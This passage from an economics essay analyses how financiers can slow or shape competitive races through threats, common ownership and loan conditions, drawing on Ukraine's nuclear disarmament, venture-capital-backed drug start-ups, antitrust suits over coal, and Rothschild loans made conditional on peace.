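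This is a demanding test, because the agreement that tempts a group away may itself be unstable. Real runners could also write a contract with penalties for breaking it. Jehiel and colleagues find that the outcome then depends on who can respond to whom. For almost any rules the seller could impose, the buyers have an agreement with side payments that leaves them better off, but the seller can design rules that tempt somebody to break any agreement it expects. The buyers may also face a legal obstacle, since competition authorities punish such agreements.

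### When there are more than two runners

With three or more runners, one can gain by staying out of the bidding. Suppose a financier's money is worth 10 to a newcomer and nothing to two established runners, but each of them would lose 30 if the newcomer were funded. Either would pay slightly more than 10 to keep the money from the newcomer, but each would rather the other paid. Jehiel and Moldovanu find this pattern in a market where a patent would help only the least efficient of three firms. They show that in equilibrium the three firms never all bid, and suggest that this kind of defensive buying may explain why some firms own patents they never use. If both established runners stay out, each counting on the other to bid, the newcomer gets the money.

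Staying out can also change who wins. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe how the French food company BSN fought the Italian Agnelli group for control of the mineral water maker Perrier. BSN eventually withdrew and sold its minority stake to Nestlé, a powerful competitor that, according to The Economist, it feared less than the Agnellis. A runner that expects to lose might likewise give up on a financier if this sends the money to a less dangerous rival.

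The hope that somebody else will pay can also stall negotiations. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) models a seller who has a deadline, meets one randomly chosen buyer in each round, and may offer that buyer a price. In one example, three buyers value the object almost equally. The first two would each lose a little if the other bought it and much more if the third did. However long the negotiation is, the seller makes no acceptable offer until the last three rounds. Until then, each of the first two hopes that the other will buy the object and keep it from the third, so neither will pay enough to make the seller stop waiting. The third buyer gets the object with probability 1/27, the chance that the seller meets it in all three of those rounds.

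If a long negotiation doesn't stall in this way, one particular buyer gets the only serious offers in almost every round. The seller can't credibly threaten to sell to anyone else, because everyone knows the seller would rather wait for that buyer. In the original model, by contrast, the seller can commit to selling to whichever buyer the refuser fears most.

### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

The title of Jehiel and colleagues' paper refers to the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, which included 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for these ageing weapons but feared that Ukraine would sell them or their nuclear material, perhaps to a country in the Middle East. Ukraine agreed to give them up. Jehiel and colleagues report that the United States first pledged $175 million, then in 1994 gave $350 million in economic aid,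 $350 million for dismantling weapons and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Jehiel and colleagues compare this to the case in which a sale would do more harm to others than it is worth to the buyer, so the seller sells to nobody and collects from everyone who fears a sale.

The comparison is loose. An unsold object in the model harms nobody, but the United States and Russia didn't want Ukraine to keep the weapons either. Russia, one of the two countries that paid, also received the warheads. Under an agreement of January 1994, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises, Ukraine was to transfer 200 warheads in ten months. Russia sent 100 tons of fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants, and the United States agreed to pay Russia $60 million towards this. Another example that Jehiel and colleagues mention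 fits better, because China kept its missiles and received something for not selling them. It agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries, and in return the United States agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports to China.

Ukraine's control over the weapons was also incomplete. An agreement of December 1991 put them under a joint command of the former Soviet republics and left the decision to use them to Russia, in consultation with Ukraine and two other republics (Skootsky, *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, 1995). An official American history quoted by the Cato Institute places the authority to launch in Moscow. In March 1993, Ukraine's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1993) described Ukraine's control as administrative and the joint command's as operational. It also insisted that Ukraine had never given up ownership of the warheads' components,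 and tied this claim to compensation. According to the historian Mariana Budjeryn in NTI's *Risky Business*, Ukraine lacked the nuclear fuel cycle needed to sustain an independent weapons programme.

A country can sell nuclear warheads without having their launch codes. A buyer that wanted the nuclear material would care more about who physically held the warheads than about who had the codes, and Ukraine had some power over that. In October 1993, Skootsky reports, Ukrainian customs officials held two warheads at a railway station near Kyiv for 17 days because the export forms did not confirm that Russia would pay for them.

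The officials were delaying a delivery to Russia, which is different from threatening to sell to somebody else. Skootsky's entries from July 1991 to early November 1993 include no Ukrainian threat to sell weapons abroad. A chronology might not include a private threat, but the order of events is also evidence against one. By May 1992, Ukraine had sent Russia all of its tactical weapons, about 2,000 by Skootsky's count. Ukraine gave up these shorter-range weapons first, although they would probably have been easier to sell than intercontinental missiles, and in late 1993 it was still asking for compensation.

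Ukrainian politicians openly threatened to keep the missiles. In June 1993, Prime Minister Leonid Kuchma said that Ukraine should temporarily confirm itself as a nuclear state. A month later, parliament voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine that treated the weapons as Ukrainian property. The Arms Control Association's *Inheriting the Bomb*, a review of Budjeryn's book, says that some members of parliament hoped to use ownership to extract more value from abroad. Delay gave Ukraine leverage, because Russia would not bring START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty with the United States, into force until Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. American officials said that, besides money, Ukraine wanted Russia to promise not to cut off its energy supplies.

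The sums on offer were also well below what Ukraine asked for. In July 1993, its defence minister said that it needed at least $3 billion and that the $135 million then available was nowhere near enough. If Ukraine had been able to charge the United States as much as it would pay to avoid the outcome it feared most, Ukraine would probably have received far more than a few hundred million dollars, given how seriously Washington took the spread of nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had a weak bargaining position. Jehiel and colleagues cite an estimate that a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year, and the warheads needed regular maintenance by Russian enterprises.

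Jehiel and colleagues concluded that Ukraine had been "amply rewarded", but Yuriy Kostenko, who led Ukraine's negotiations with Russia in 1993, remembers a country in economic ruin. "The West turned away from us," he told openDemocracy. His complaint points to a risk of commitment that the model leaves out, because its buyers pay in full when the seller commits. Ukraine received much of its reward as promises of future help, and it lost its means of enforcing those promises when it gave up the weapons.

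## Owning a stake in both runners

A financier that owns part of a runner shares the runner's losses, so it has less reason to carry out a threat to fund a rival. In the example where a runner loses 30 if its rival is funded, the financier could earn 10 by funding the rival. If it owned a fifth of the runner, it would lose 6 on its shares and still come out 4 ahead. If it owned two fifths, it would lose 12, more than it would earn, so the runner could safely ignore the threat.

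Common ownership, where one investor holds stakes in both runners, may also change how hard they compete. The investor gets part of the prize whoever wins and bears part of both runners' costs. If the runners' managers take the investor's interests into account, they have less reason to race.

### How much smaller the prize becomes

Suppose each runner's managers treat a unit of the rival's profit as worth w units of their own. At w = 0 they ignore the rival's profit, and at w = 1 they behave as if the two companies had merged. In the lottery contest, the first runner then chooses its effort x to maximise

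Vx/(x + y) − ax + w[Vy/(x + y) − by]

More effort raises the first runner's chance of winning and lowers its rival's by the same amount. The managers count the gain in full and subtract w times the loss, so the best effort satisfies

(1 − w)Vy/(x + y)² = a

This is the ordinary condition with the prize reduced from V to (1 − w)V. The rival's cost drops out because the first runner can't change it. Total effort becomes (1 − w)V/(a + b). With a prize of 100 and costs of 1, a weight of 0.2 lowers total effort from 50 to 40. Each runner still wins half the time but spends 5 less, so its expected profit rises from 25 to 30.

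The weight w can differ greatly from the size of the stake. In the usual formula, managers maximise their shareholders' combined wealth, counting each shareholder's interests in proportion to its votes. Suppose an investor owns 20 percent of each runner, and each runner has a founder who owns the other 80 percent and nothing in the rival. Then w is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.06, and total effort falls only to 47. If 80 shareholders with 1 percent each replace each founder, w rises to 0.2²/0.048, or about 0.83, and total effort falls to about 8. Managers seem unlikely to defer so completely to a 20 percent shareholder, which is one reason to treat the formula with caution.

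A shared investor reduces total effort less when one runner is outside its portfolio. Without a shared investor, three equal runners put in a total of 66.7 units of effort. If two of them share an investor and give each other's profit a weight of 0.2, the third raises its effort from 22.2 to 23.4 units, and its chance of winning rises from 33 to 37.5 percent. Total effort falls to 62.5 units, a drop of 6 percent, compared with 20 percent if all three shared the investor.

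### Counting the rival's share of a disaster

The weight a runner places on its rival's payoff reduces the value of winning, but it also makes the runner count more of the damage from a disaster that hurts both. Suppose skipping a precaution would cause each runner 60 in expected damage. A separately owned runner counts only its own 60, while a runner with a weight of 0.2 also counts 12 of its rival's loss, for a total of 72. If the precaution costs 65, only the runner that counts 72 takes it.

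Both effects reduce effort when speed itself is dangerous. If each unit of effort by either runner causes 0.25 of expected damage to each of them, separately owned runners put in 40 units in total. When each runner gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.2, the total falls to 30.8. This is a 23 percent cut, compared with 20 percent when effort does no damage.

Common ownership also lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because a rival's success is no longer a complete loss. In their model, putting a weight of 0.2 on the rival's success lowers enmity from its maximum of 1 to 0.8. A leader that is 0.4 ahead then raises its precautions from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 50 percent. Their teams have no shareholders, so applying the formula to common ownership is an inference. The calculation also leaves out harm to bystanders, though a common owner might count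 some of that harm if its other investments would suffer too.

### New money and shared knowledge

An investor gives a runner money to race with only if it buys newly issued shares, because payment for existing shares goes to the previous shareholder. If the new money lowers both runners' unit costs by 20 percent, it exactly cancels the effect of a weight of 0.2. If it halves their costs, total effort rises to 80, above the original 50, so a common owner can weaken the rivalry and still speed up the race.

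Owning a stake in both runners can also raise effort when knowledge passes between them. Suppose a research project costs a runner 10 and earns it 9.5, while the rival would gain 5 by learning from the results. A separately owned runner would drop the project. A runner that shares an owner with its rival, and puts a weight of 0.2 on the rival's gains and losses, would count 1 of the rival's gain and go ahead. If the project earned 10.5 but took 5 in sales from the rival, the same weight would lead the runner to drop a project it would otherwise have started.

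*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) analyses this tradeoff for competing firms that do research to lower their costs. Common ownership increases research only if enough knowledge spills over to rivals. When spillovers are moderate, common ownership leads firms to do more research but produce less, so the case for it is much weaker if only the benefit to consumers counts.

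Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, looked for both effects among US public companies. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and sales to measure how directly the firms competed. IBM and Intel had similar technologies but sold different products, while IBM and Apple were similar in both. Greater common ownership was associated with more innovation at about half the companies, those whose technology mattered most to firms with the same owners. It was associated with less innovation at the other half, which mostly competed with such firms for customers.

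Two runners after the same prize are likely to resemble IBM and Apple, so the theory gives no clear prediction for them. The causal evidence is also limited. Antón and colleagues tested whether common ownership caused the differences by studying the asset manager BlackRock's purchase of its competitor BGI, which suddenly gave many companies more owners in common. They found some sign that common ownership increased patenting between technologically similar firms, but no effect on research spending and no robust evidence that it reduced innovation between competitors.

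### Lenders with two borrowers

A bank that lends to both runners has some of the same interests as a common owner. *Collusion and the Banking Structure of a Duopoly* (Poitevin, 1989) argues that an indebted firm has a reason to gamble with its lender's money, so two competitors with separate banks may both compete more aggressively. In the paper's account, a bank that lends to both loses when one borrower's aggression bankrupts the other, and it can write loan terms that soften the competition.

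A shared lender may also learn both runners' secrets. In *Proprietary Information, Financial Intermediation, and Research Incentives*, Bhattacharya and Chiesa (1995) compare firms that each have their own lender with firms that share one. Separate lenders keep unfinished research private, while a shared lender can pass it on to other firms. This helps those firms finish, but a firm that expects it has less reason to do the research. By choosing a lender, a firm therefore commits to secrecy or to sharing. Sharing has a further drawback in a dangerous race, because it could help a careless laggard catch up with the leader.

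Cestone and White (2003), in *Anticompetitive Financial Contracting*, ask when a financier that hasn't promised exclusivity will still refuse to fund its client's rival. Suppose a runner is worth 100 if its rival gets no money and 60 if it does. A bank that the runner owes 50 is repaid either way, so it loses nothing on that loan by lending to the rival. An investor that owns 30 percent of a debt-free runner would lose 12 on its shares if it funded the rival. Owning shares can therefore give a financier a reason to refuse the rival that holding a safe loan doesn't. But Cestone and White find that this effect is weaker when lenders compete more, since the rival can then borrow elsewhere.

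### Drug start-ups that share an investor

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, are well placed to influence them because they often sit on the board and they decide whether to fund the next stage of development. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studies what these investors do when one drug start-up in their portfolio gets ahead of another.

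An earlier version of the study, in Liu's *Essays on Private Equity and Healthcare* (2022), covers 1,045 projects in Phase I, the first trials in people. These belonged to 481 US start-ups backed by 764 venture capital firms between 2005 and 2018. In a typical quarter, 39 percent of the start-ups shared an investor with a close competitor. When a project reached Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, the researchers followed the other Phase I projects for the same type of disease.

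A laggard that shared an investor with the project that had advanced was 1.9 percentage points less likely to advance in a given quarter than one that didn't. This comparison could mislead if investors deliberately choose pairs of projects that are unlikely to succeed together. The researchers therefore made a second estimate using the distance between start-ups. Neighbours are more likely to share an investor, but distance shouldn't otherwise affect whether one drug advances and the other doesn't. By this estimate, sharing an investor reduced the laggard's chance of advancing by 7 percentage points.

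The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The spread of the data implies that an average project had only about a 1.8 percent chance of advancing in any quarter, so a 7-percentage-point drop is possible only for projects with a much higher chance.

Withheld money seems to explain much of the effect. After a competitor advanced, an investor with stakes in both start-ups was less likely to fund the laggard again, by 3 percentage points in the simple comparison and 13.3 in the one based on distance. Other venture capital firms didn't replace the missing money. Even among projects without bad trial results, the laggards did worse, so investors were probably holding back some drugs that might have worked.

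Knowledge at Wharton describes one case from the study. In 2012, the venture capital firm NEA had stakes in Intarcia and Rhythm, two Boston start-ups with obesity drugs in Phase I. Rhythm reached Phase II by December. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity project and turned to diabetes.

Such an investor may be avoiding the cost of developing two similar drugs, or it may be protecting the survivor from competition. The researchers changed their emphasis between versions. In one abstract, Li, Liu and Taylor wrote that common ownership leads venture capital firms to stifle competition in limited circumstances, while Liu stressed the savings. The published version reports signs of both motives. The effects were stronger where research cost more, which fits the motive of saving money, and where projects were more alike and had fewer competitors.

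With either motive, the investor's effect on a race depends on timing. An investor that funds both start-ups until one gets ahead may create a race and later end it. Ending the race doesn't necessarily delay the first drug, because the leader keeps its funding. The study measured the laggards' progress, not the leader's speed. But a laggard that has lost its funding can't make a reckless attempt to catch up.

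### Faster growth across other industries

*Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2023) found that start-ups usually benefit from sharing an investor with another company in their industry. Between 2000 and 2016, eight US states began to let companies waive claims against investors and directors who took a business opportunity elsewhere. This made it safer for a venture capital firm to back several companies in one industry. Among about 15,000 start-ups that Eldar and Grennan followed from 1995 to 2018, those incorporated in the eight states became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor after the change.

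They then used the legal changes to estimate how sharing an investor affected a start-up. Sharing an investor was associated with 1.14 more rounds of funding, when the median start-up raised only two. The chance of a stock market listing was 3.7 percentage points higher, and the chance of failure was 12.5 percentage points lower. An earlier version written with Katherine Waldock, *Common Ownership and Startup Growth*, also found that start-ups sharing an investor raised more capital.

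Knowledge seems to pass between start-ups through their directors. Start-ups with no venture capitalist on the board gained little or nothing from a shared investor, while those whose directors sat on other start-ups' boards gained the most. The same access can hurt a company. The security firm Alarm.com sued its investor ABS Capital Partners, accusing it of misusing confidential information, after ABS backed a direct competitor.

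These results are less secure than the large sample suggests. Common investment was already rising slightly before the laws changed, and about two thirds of the observations come from companies incorporated in Delaware. Eldar and Grennan accept that something else connected with the laws might have affected the start-ups. They also use broad industry categories. As Liu points out, they put all pharmaceutical companies in one category, so many of the start-ups that shared an investor weren't rivals in any race.

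*Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two studies. Leccese sorted technology start-ups funded between 2008 and 2021 into about 200 narrow lines of business. The first start-up an investor backed in a line of business did worse after the investor also backed a competitor. The second start-up raised at least 48 percent more venture capital than start-ups that shared no investor with a competitor, partly because investors choose better the second time. When an investor backed both in the same year, both benefited.

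The first runner to take an investor's money runs the risk that the investor will later find a more promising rival and give it more help. Leccese notes that founders usually can't write a contract that prevents this.

### Whether managers listen

The effect of common ownership on public companies is much more disputed, because a large fund may own a few percent of each of hundreds of firms and have no seat on any of their boards. Liu lists three studies that found less competition between companies with common owners and eight that present opposing evidence.

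Airlines are the best-known case of common ownership. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that it raised fares on the average US route by 3 to 7 percent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone later reanalysed the evidence and traced the link between common ownership and fares to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines.

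Managers may not know or care what else their shareholders own. A founder with most of the votes can ignore a minority investor. In the drug study, the effects were stronger for venture capital firms with larger stakes and fewer other investments, which have the power to intervene and a reason to pay attention. The weight w is therefore probably much closer to zero for an index fund than for a specialist investor whose money both runners need.

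### The competition-law objection

An investor with influence may break the law by using it. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids investors from buying or using shares in ways that substantially lessen competition, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. A slowdown arranged through common owners could fall under both, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

A lawsuit over coal concerns a similar situation. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which held shares in competing coal producers. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024), the states alleged that the three had together pressed the producers to cut output. As part of their evidence, the states cited the managers' decisions to join investor groups committed to reducing emissions. The states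 argued that concern about climate change didn't excuse an illegal deal.

In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law reported in *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). He did not find that the investors had broken the law, and ESG Today reports that he thought the states might fail to prove their case. The states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, and he called the circumstantial evidence "a close call".

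Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it may not urge any company to take a particular step to reduce carbon emissions. It also may not threaten to sell a company's shares to influence the company. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, singled out this second promise. A financier that accepted the same terms could no longer influence the companies it backs by threatening to sell its shares.

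BlackRock and State Street were still contesting the case in April 2026. Texas may change its position, because its incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all of his predecessor's lawsuits, as Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*.

An investor that acted alone and asked both runners to do the same safety test would avoid the charge of conspiring with other investors, but it could still face a claim that it had used its shares to lessen competition. The Clayton Act exempts passive investors, but an investor that demands safety tests would have trouble calling itself passive. A required test would probably be easier to defend than a limit on the runners' speed, because it doesn't directly restrict what they produce. In Gan's model, however, the speed limit removes most of the danger.

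## When financiers compete with one another

A runner that dislikes a safety test or a speed limit can look for a backer that requires neither. A financier therefore can't impose conditions that hurt the runner more than it gains by choosing that financier over the next best source of money.

Suppose a financier offers a runner $10 billion with conditions at 5 percent interest, and the cheapest loan without conditions is at 7 percent. The financier's loan saves the runner $200 million a year, so the runner will accept conditions that cost it up to that much. If a new lender offers the same sum without conditions at 5.5 percent, the runner will accept conditions that cost it up to only $50 million a year.

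Some conditions, such as a delay, cost the runner once instead of every year. A saving of $200 million a year on a five-year loan is worth about $820 million at the start, discounted at 7 percent. If the prize is worth $20 billion and each month of delay lowers the runner's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, each month costs the runner an expected $600 million. The runner would therefore accept a one-month safety review to get the saving, but would refuse a two-month review, which would cost $1.2 billion.

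A financier can ask a runner for more if it would fund the rival should the runner refuse. But when money is plentiful, the rival will find funding anyway, so the threat adds little to the financier's bargaining power.

### Why lenders drop their conditions

In a simple example, two lenders can each raise money at 5 percent, and both want runners to be safe. Each offers a runner $10 billion at 5 percent on the condition that it takes a precaution costing $200 million a year. One lender then drops the condition and charges 6 percent. The runner pays $100 million more in interest but saves $200 million on the precaution, and the lender earns an extra $100 million. The other lender can win the runner back by also dropping the condition and charging 5.5 percent. If they keep undercutting each other, both end up lending at 5 percent with no condition.

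A precaution that protects the loan can survive this competition. Suppose it costs the runner $50 million a year and reduces the lender's expected losses from default by $100 million. A lender that stopped requiring it would have to charge $100 million more to break even, so the runner would rather take the precaution. Competition therefore tends to remove the conditions that protect bystanders and keep the ones that protect lenders.

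In economics, common agency means that several parties, called principals, contract with the same agent. Here the lenders are the principals and the runner is the agent. The central difficulty, according to *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026), is that each principal's best offer depends on what its rivals offer, because the agent compares them. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) points out that the agent is also better informed, because it knows what every principal has offered. A runner can therefore tell one lender that another has waived a condition, and the first lender may have no way to check.

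The runner can also borrow from several lenders at once. It might take $9 billion from a lender that limits its speed and $1 billion from one that doesn't, and use the second loan to get around the limit. The second lender makes the first loan riskier but doesn't bear the resulting loss on it.

Lenders could agree not to fund a careless runner, but the better such an embargo works, the more tempting it is to break. If it leaves a runner willing to pay 15 percent interest, a lender that can raise money at 5 percent would earn $1 billion a year by lending it $10 billion. According to Flandreau and Flores in *The Peaceful Conspiracy* (2012), Schultz and Weingast doubted in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) that credit embargoes on governments could survive this kind of free riding.

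Schultz and Weingast argue that liberal governments can borrow more for a long international rivalry because their institutions let lenders punish leaders who default. By the same logic, a runner that can reassure ordinary lenders about repayment has less need for a financier who imposes conditions.

Institutions that lend for public purposes face the same competition. *Polanyi Redux* (2011), an earlier version of Flandreau and Flores's study, mentions the allegation that Chinese lenders in Africa undercut the World Bank's conditions.

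### The bankers' peace

The European bond market between 1815 and 1914 is a good place to look for an exception. European states were rivals, and wars were expensive. *Central Banks at War* (Poast 2015) cites a finding that 93 percent of states have borrowed in some form to pay for war. A lender that could withhold money from a government preparing to fight might have had a lot of influence.

Karl Polanyi claimed in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that a small group of international bankers had used this influence to keep the peace. He called them *haute finance* and placed the Rothschild family's bank at their centre. By his count, England, France, Prussia, Austria and Italy fought one another for only eighteen months in a hundred years, apart from the Crimean War. Some people at the time had the same impression, including Camillo Cavour, who was trying to borrow for a war against Austria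 in 1859 when he complained that bankers everywhere had organised "a kind of conspiracy in favor of peace."

Polanyi didn't explain why bankers would want peace or how they could stop others from lending. Flandreau and Flores offer an answer to both questions, based on what investors knew about foreign governments.

An ordinary investor in London couldn't easily tell a reliable government from an unreliable one. The bank that arranged a loan knew more, but it earned a fee on every bond it sold, so it had a reason to praise bad ones. Suppose a bank can earn 5 by passing off a bad bond as a good one, after which nobody trusts it again. A small bank whose future fees are worth 2 gains by cheating, while a dominant bank whose future fees are worth 50 doesn't. Investors who understand this will trust the dominant bank's recommendation, which brings it more business.

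The London market for foreign government loans was concentrated. Flandreau and Flores found that the three largest banks arranged 73 percent of these loans in 1818–25 and still had 52 percent in the last two decades before the First World War. The Rothschilds led in every period studied. Between 1845 and 1877 they arranged only 20 of 132 loans, but those 20 made up 43 percent of the money.

War made default more likely, and a default would damage the reputation of the bank that had recommended the bonds. The Rothschilds therefore had a selfish reason to avoid financing governments that were about to fight. They could also refuse new loans to a defaulter more easily than most lenders could. Once the Rothschilds had sold the bonds, the investors bore the loss, so the bank wasn't tempted to lend again in the hope of recovering its own money.

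An embargo is usually weak because it needs other suppliers to cooperate. Under this explanation, the Rothschilds didn't need the other banks' cooperation, because a lesser bank that took the business couldn't supply the Rothschild name.

### What the Rothschild name was worth

Flandreau and Flores's figures can be used to estimate roughly how demanding the Rothschilds' conditions could be. They recorded how much more interest each government that issued bonds in London between 1845 and 1877 paid than Britain did. Here, a £10 million loan is used as an illustration to convert that difference into extra interest per year.

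| Borrower | Extra interest, all banks | Extra interest, Rothschilds | Yearly saving on £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no earlier default | 4.78% | 1.72% | £306,000 |
| Established, with an earlier default or renegotiation | 3.92% | 3.06% | £86,000 |
| Established, no earlier default | 2.44% | 2.39% | £5,000 |

On these figures, the Rothschilds could have asked a great deal of a new state but almost nothing of an established one with a clean record. Competition from Barings, the other prestigious bank, also limited what the Rothschilds could ask of reliable borrowers, since a government could switch between the two banks without paying much more.

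The table probably overstates the value of the Rothschild name to new states, because the Rothschilds chose their clients and some of the saving may reflect safer borrowers. Flandreau and Flores try to correct for this by following countries that changed banks. Five countries with clean records moved from an ordinary bank to the Rothschilds between 1852 and 1871, and their extra interest fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

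However, one of the five was Turkey, whose extra interest fell by 3.59 points in 1855, when Britain and France guaranteed its loan. Without Turkey, the average fall is about 1 point. Another of the five was France, which moved to the Rothschilds in 1871, just after its war with Prussia. Any bank might have got France better terms then than during the fighting.

A case from Brazil comes closer to isolating the effect of a financier's name. In August 1824 a group of banks led by Thomas Wilson offered Brazilian bonds at £75 each but failed to sell much of the issue. Five months later *The Times* reported that the Rothschilds would take the rest at £85. Flandreau and Flores found no other news about Brazil in the press in that period. They estimate that the Rothschilds' involvement cut Brazil's extra interest by half a percentage point to one percentage point. On £10 million of debt, that would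 save £50,000 to £100,000 a year.

### Lending to Belgium on condition of peace

The Rothschilds should have had the most leverage over new states like Belgium, which broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. The Dutch king invaded in August 1831, and French troops drove the Dutch army out. Prussia, Austria and Russia disliked the revolution, so a small war risked becoming a general one. The five great powers were trying to settle the matter at a conference in London.

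Flandreau and Flores found the loan contract that Belgium signed with the Rothschilds in December 1831. Its ninth article let the bank reduce or suspend its payments if one of the five powers intervened without the conference's authority, so Belgium stood to lose money if it drew France back into the fighting. Because the bank paid in instalments over several months, it could see what happened before paying the next one. Earlier writers had thought that the article forbade war between Belgium and the Netherlands, but the two were already at war, and the Rothschilds had no hold over the Dutch, who weren't borrowing.

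The Rothschilds also used their loans to put pressure on the great powers that might join in. A loan to Austria in March 1831 included a no-war condition, and before a loan to France in April, the French finance minister had to declare publicly that his country had no warlike purpose. Russia asked for a loan in late 1832 and didn't get one. *The Times* reported that some lesser banks were considering the loan, but the paper doubted that they could sell the bonds in such a nervous market.

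In 1836 Belgium tried to escape the Rothschilds' terms by offering a loan of 30 million francs to its own public without their help. Speculators bought most of the bonds, and the government reportedly had to buy back almost two thirds of them to support the price. When it returned to the Rothschilds in 1838, the new contract included the same clause.

The last dispute was over territory that Belgium refused to give up. In early 1839 the Rothschilds declined to lend to Belgium until it signed a peace treaty. They explained in a letter that their goodwill didn't extend to "giving them a stick for them to kick us with." Belgium signed in April, and the Rothschilds provided two short-term loans around the same time.

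It's hard to separate the bank's influence from that of the great powers, who also wanted Belgium to sign. But a letter in the Rothschild papers quotes a Belgian representative boasting that with 30 million from the bank, Belgium could ignore France and Britain and block the peace. If that was more than bravado, the bank's refusal to lend made the diplomats' pressure more effective. The case also fits the ceiling well, because Belgium had already tried its next best source of money and knew how bad it was.

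### Wars that found money anyway

Flandreau and Flores matched 380 foreign government loans issued in London to records of wars. Only 19 of the loans, or 5 percent, went to countries that were then at war. Flandreau and Flores treat this as partial support for Polanyi, but the percentage means little unless we know how often the borrowers were at war. If a typical borrower spent one year in twenty fighting, lenders who ignored war would produce the same 5 percent.

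They also counted 51 wars between 1845 and 1913 and found loans raised in London during ten of them. Bankers did not necessarily refuse to lend in all of the other 41, because the count leaves out loans raised in Paris or Amsterdam, and some governments may have paid for their wars without foreign money.

Of the wars between great powers, only the Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 led to loans in London. The only loan the Rothschilds or Barings made for a war involving a great power was the 1855 loan to Turkey for the Crimean War. That loan was safe for the Rothschilds because Britain and France would have paid if Turkey hadn't.

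Both banks sometimes lent to countries at war. The Rothschilds lent to Brazil in 1852 and 1865, and Barings lent to Argentina in 1866. The two later loans came during the War of the Triple Alliance, in which Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay fought Paraguay. By some reports, about 70 percent of Paraguay's population died. Flandreau and Flores explain that the borrowers were expected to win and that the conflict did not threaten the wider balance of power. The banks chose their loans cautiously to protect their own reputations, without considering the people of Paraguay.

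A borrower that wants something more than cheap credit may turn to another lender when its usual one refuses, as France did in 1870. The Rothschilds had issued its earlier foreign loans but refused to fund the war against Prussia. France borrowed instead from Morgan, then a second-rank bank, and continued the war. It paid 3.81 percentage points more than Britain, compared with 1.16 in peacetime, and had to sell the bonds at a 20 percent discount.

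When Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, it asked Barings for help, but Barings refused to let its name appear. Three other banks, including the Hong Kong and Shanghai Bank, arranged two loans that year at 3.56 and 3.77 percentage points above British rates. After Japan had won several battles, the same banks arranged two more at 2.19 points above British rates, less than Japan had paid in peacetime. Rumours then spread that Barings and the Rothschilds would take part in Japan's next loans. A financier that refuses to back a competitor because of its conduct may therefore lose its influence permanently if the competitor succeeds with other funding.

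### Other explanations for cautious lenders

Two other scholars explain the bond market's behaviour without relying on a dominant bank. One of them, Jonathan Kirshner, argues, according to Flandreau and Flores, that bankers generally dislike war because it brings inflation and unpredictable interest rates. Lenders may therefore each charge a warlike government more without agreeing to do so. Rivals can't break this pattern by undercutting, because no lender is giving up a profitable loan. But it can't produce a detailed requirement like Belgium's ninth article, because no single lender has enough power to insist on one.

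Michael Tomz argues that governments earn good terms by repaying their debts over a long period, and that cooperation among lenders has had remarkably little effect on borrowers. Flandreau and Flores's own table partly supports him. Established borrowers with clean records paid about half as much extra interest as new ones and gained almost nothing from the Rothschild name. A prestigious lender's leverage may therefore be temporary, greatest when a borrower is unknown and declining as the borrower makes payments on time.

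Shea (2020), in *Money Talks*, found that the Rothschilds' bank didn't constrain Austrian foreign policy, but helped avert war several times by helping Austria and other powers learn about each other's intentions and resolve during crises. A bank in this role needs the trust of both sides but doesn't need to offer better terms than its competitors, so it can still be effective when competition limits the conditions it can impose. In a stag hunt, where the two sides need only mutual assurance to cooperate, such a bank could be more useful than one that threatens to withhold money.

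Financiers could also make money from wars. Flandreau and Flores mention Ouvrard, who grew rich financing Napoleon, and Bleichröder, who grew rich financing the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck. A group that includes people like these won't stay united in support of peace for long unless something other than goodwill restrains its members.

By the end of the nineteenth century, investors had good reason to fear a great war. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005) quotes an 1885 warning in *The Economist* that such a war would drive down the price of European government bonds and probably bankrupt Russia. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch expected securities to fall by 25 to 50 percent as soon as war broke out. Few commentators disagreed. In July 1914 a Russian diplomat in Berlin warned a German colleague that German investors would pay for Austria's policy.

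The war came anyway, which isn't surprising if Flandreau and Flores's earlier figures still held. The governments that could start the most destructive war were mostly established borrowers, and for those with clean repayment records, the most reputable banker's backing lowered the interest rate by only about a twentieth of a percentage point.

### Rationing arms to Israel and the Arab states

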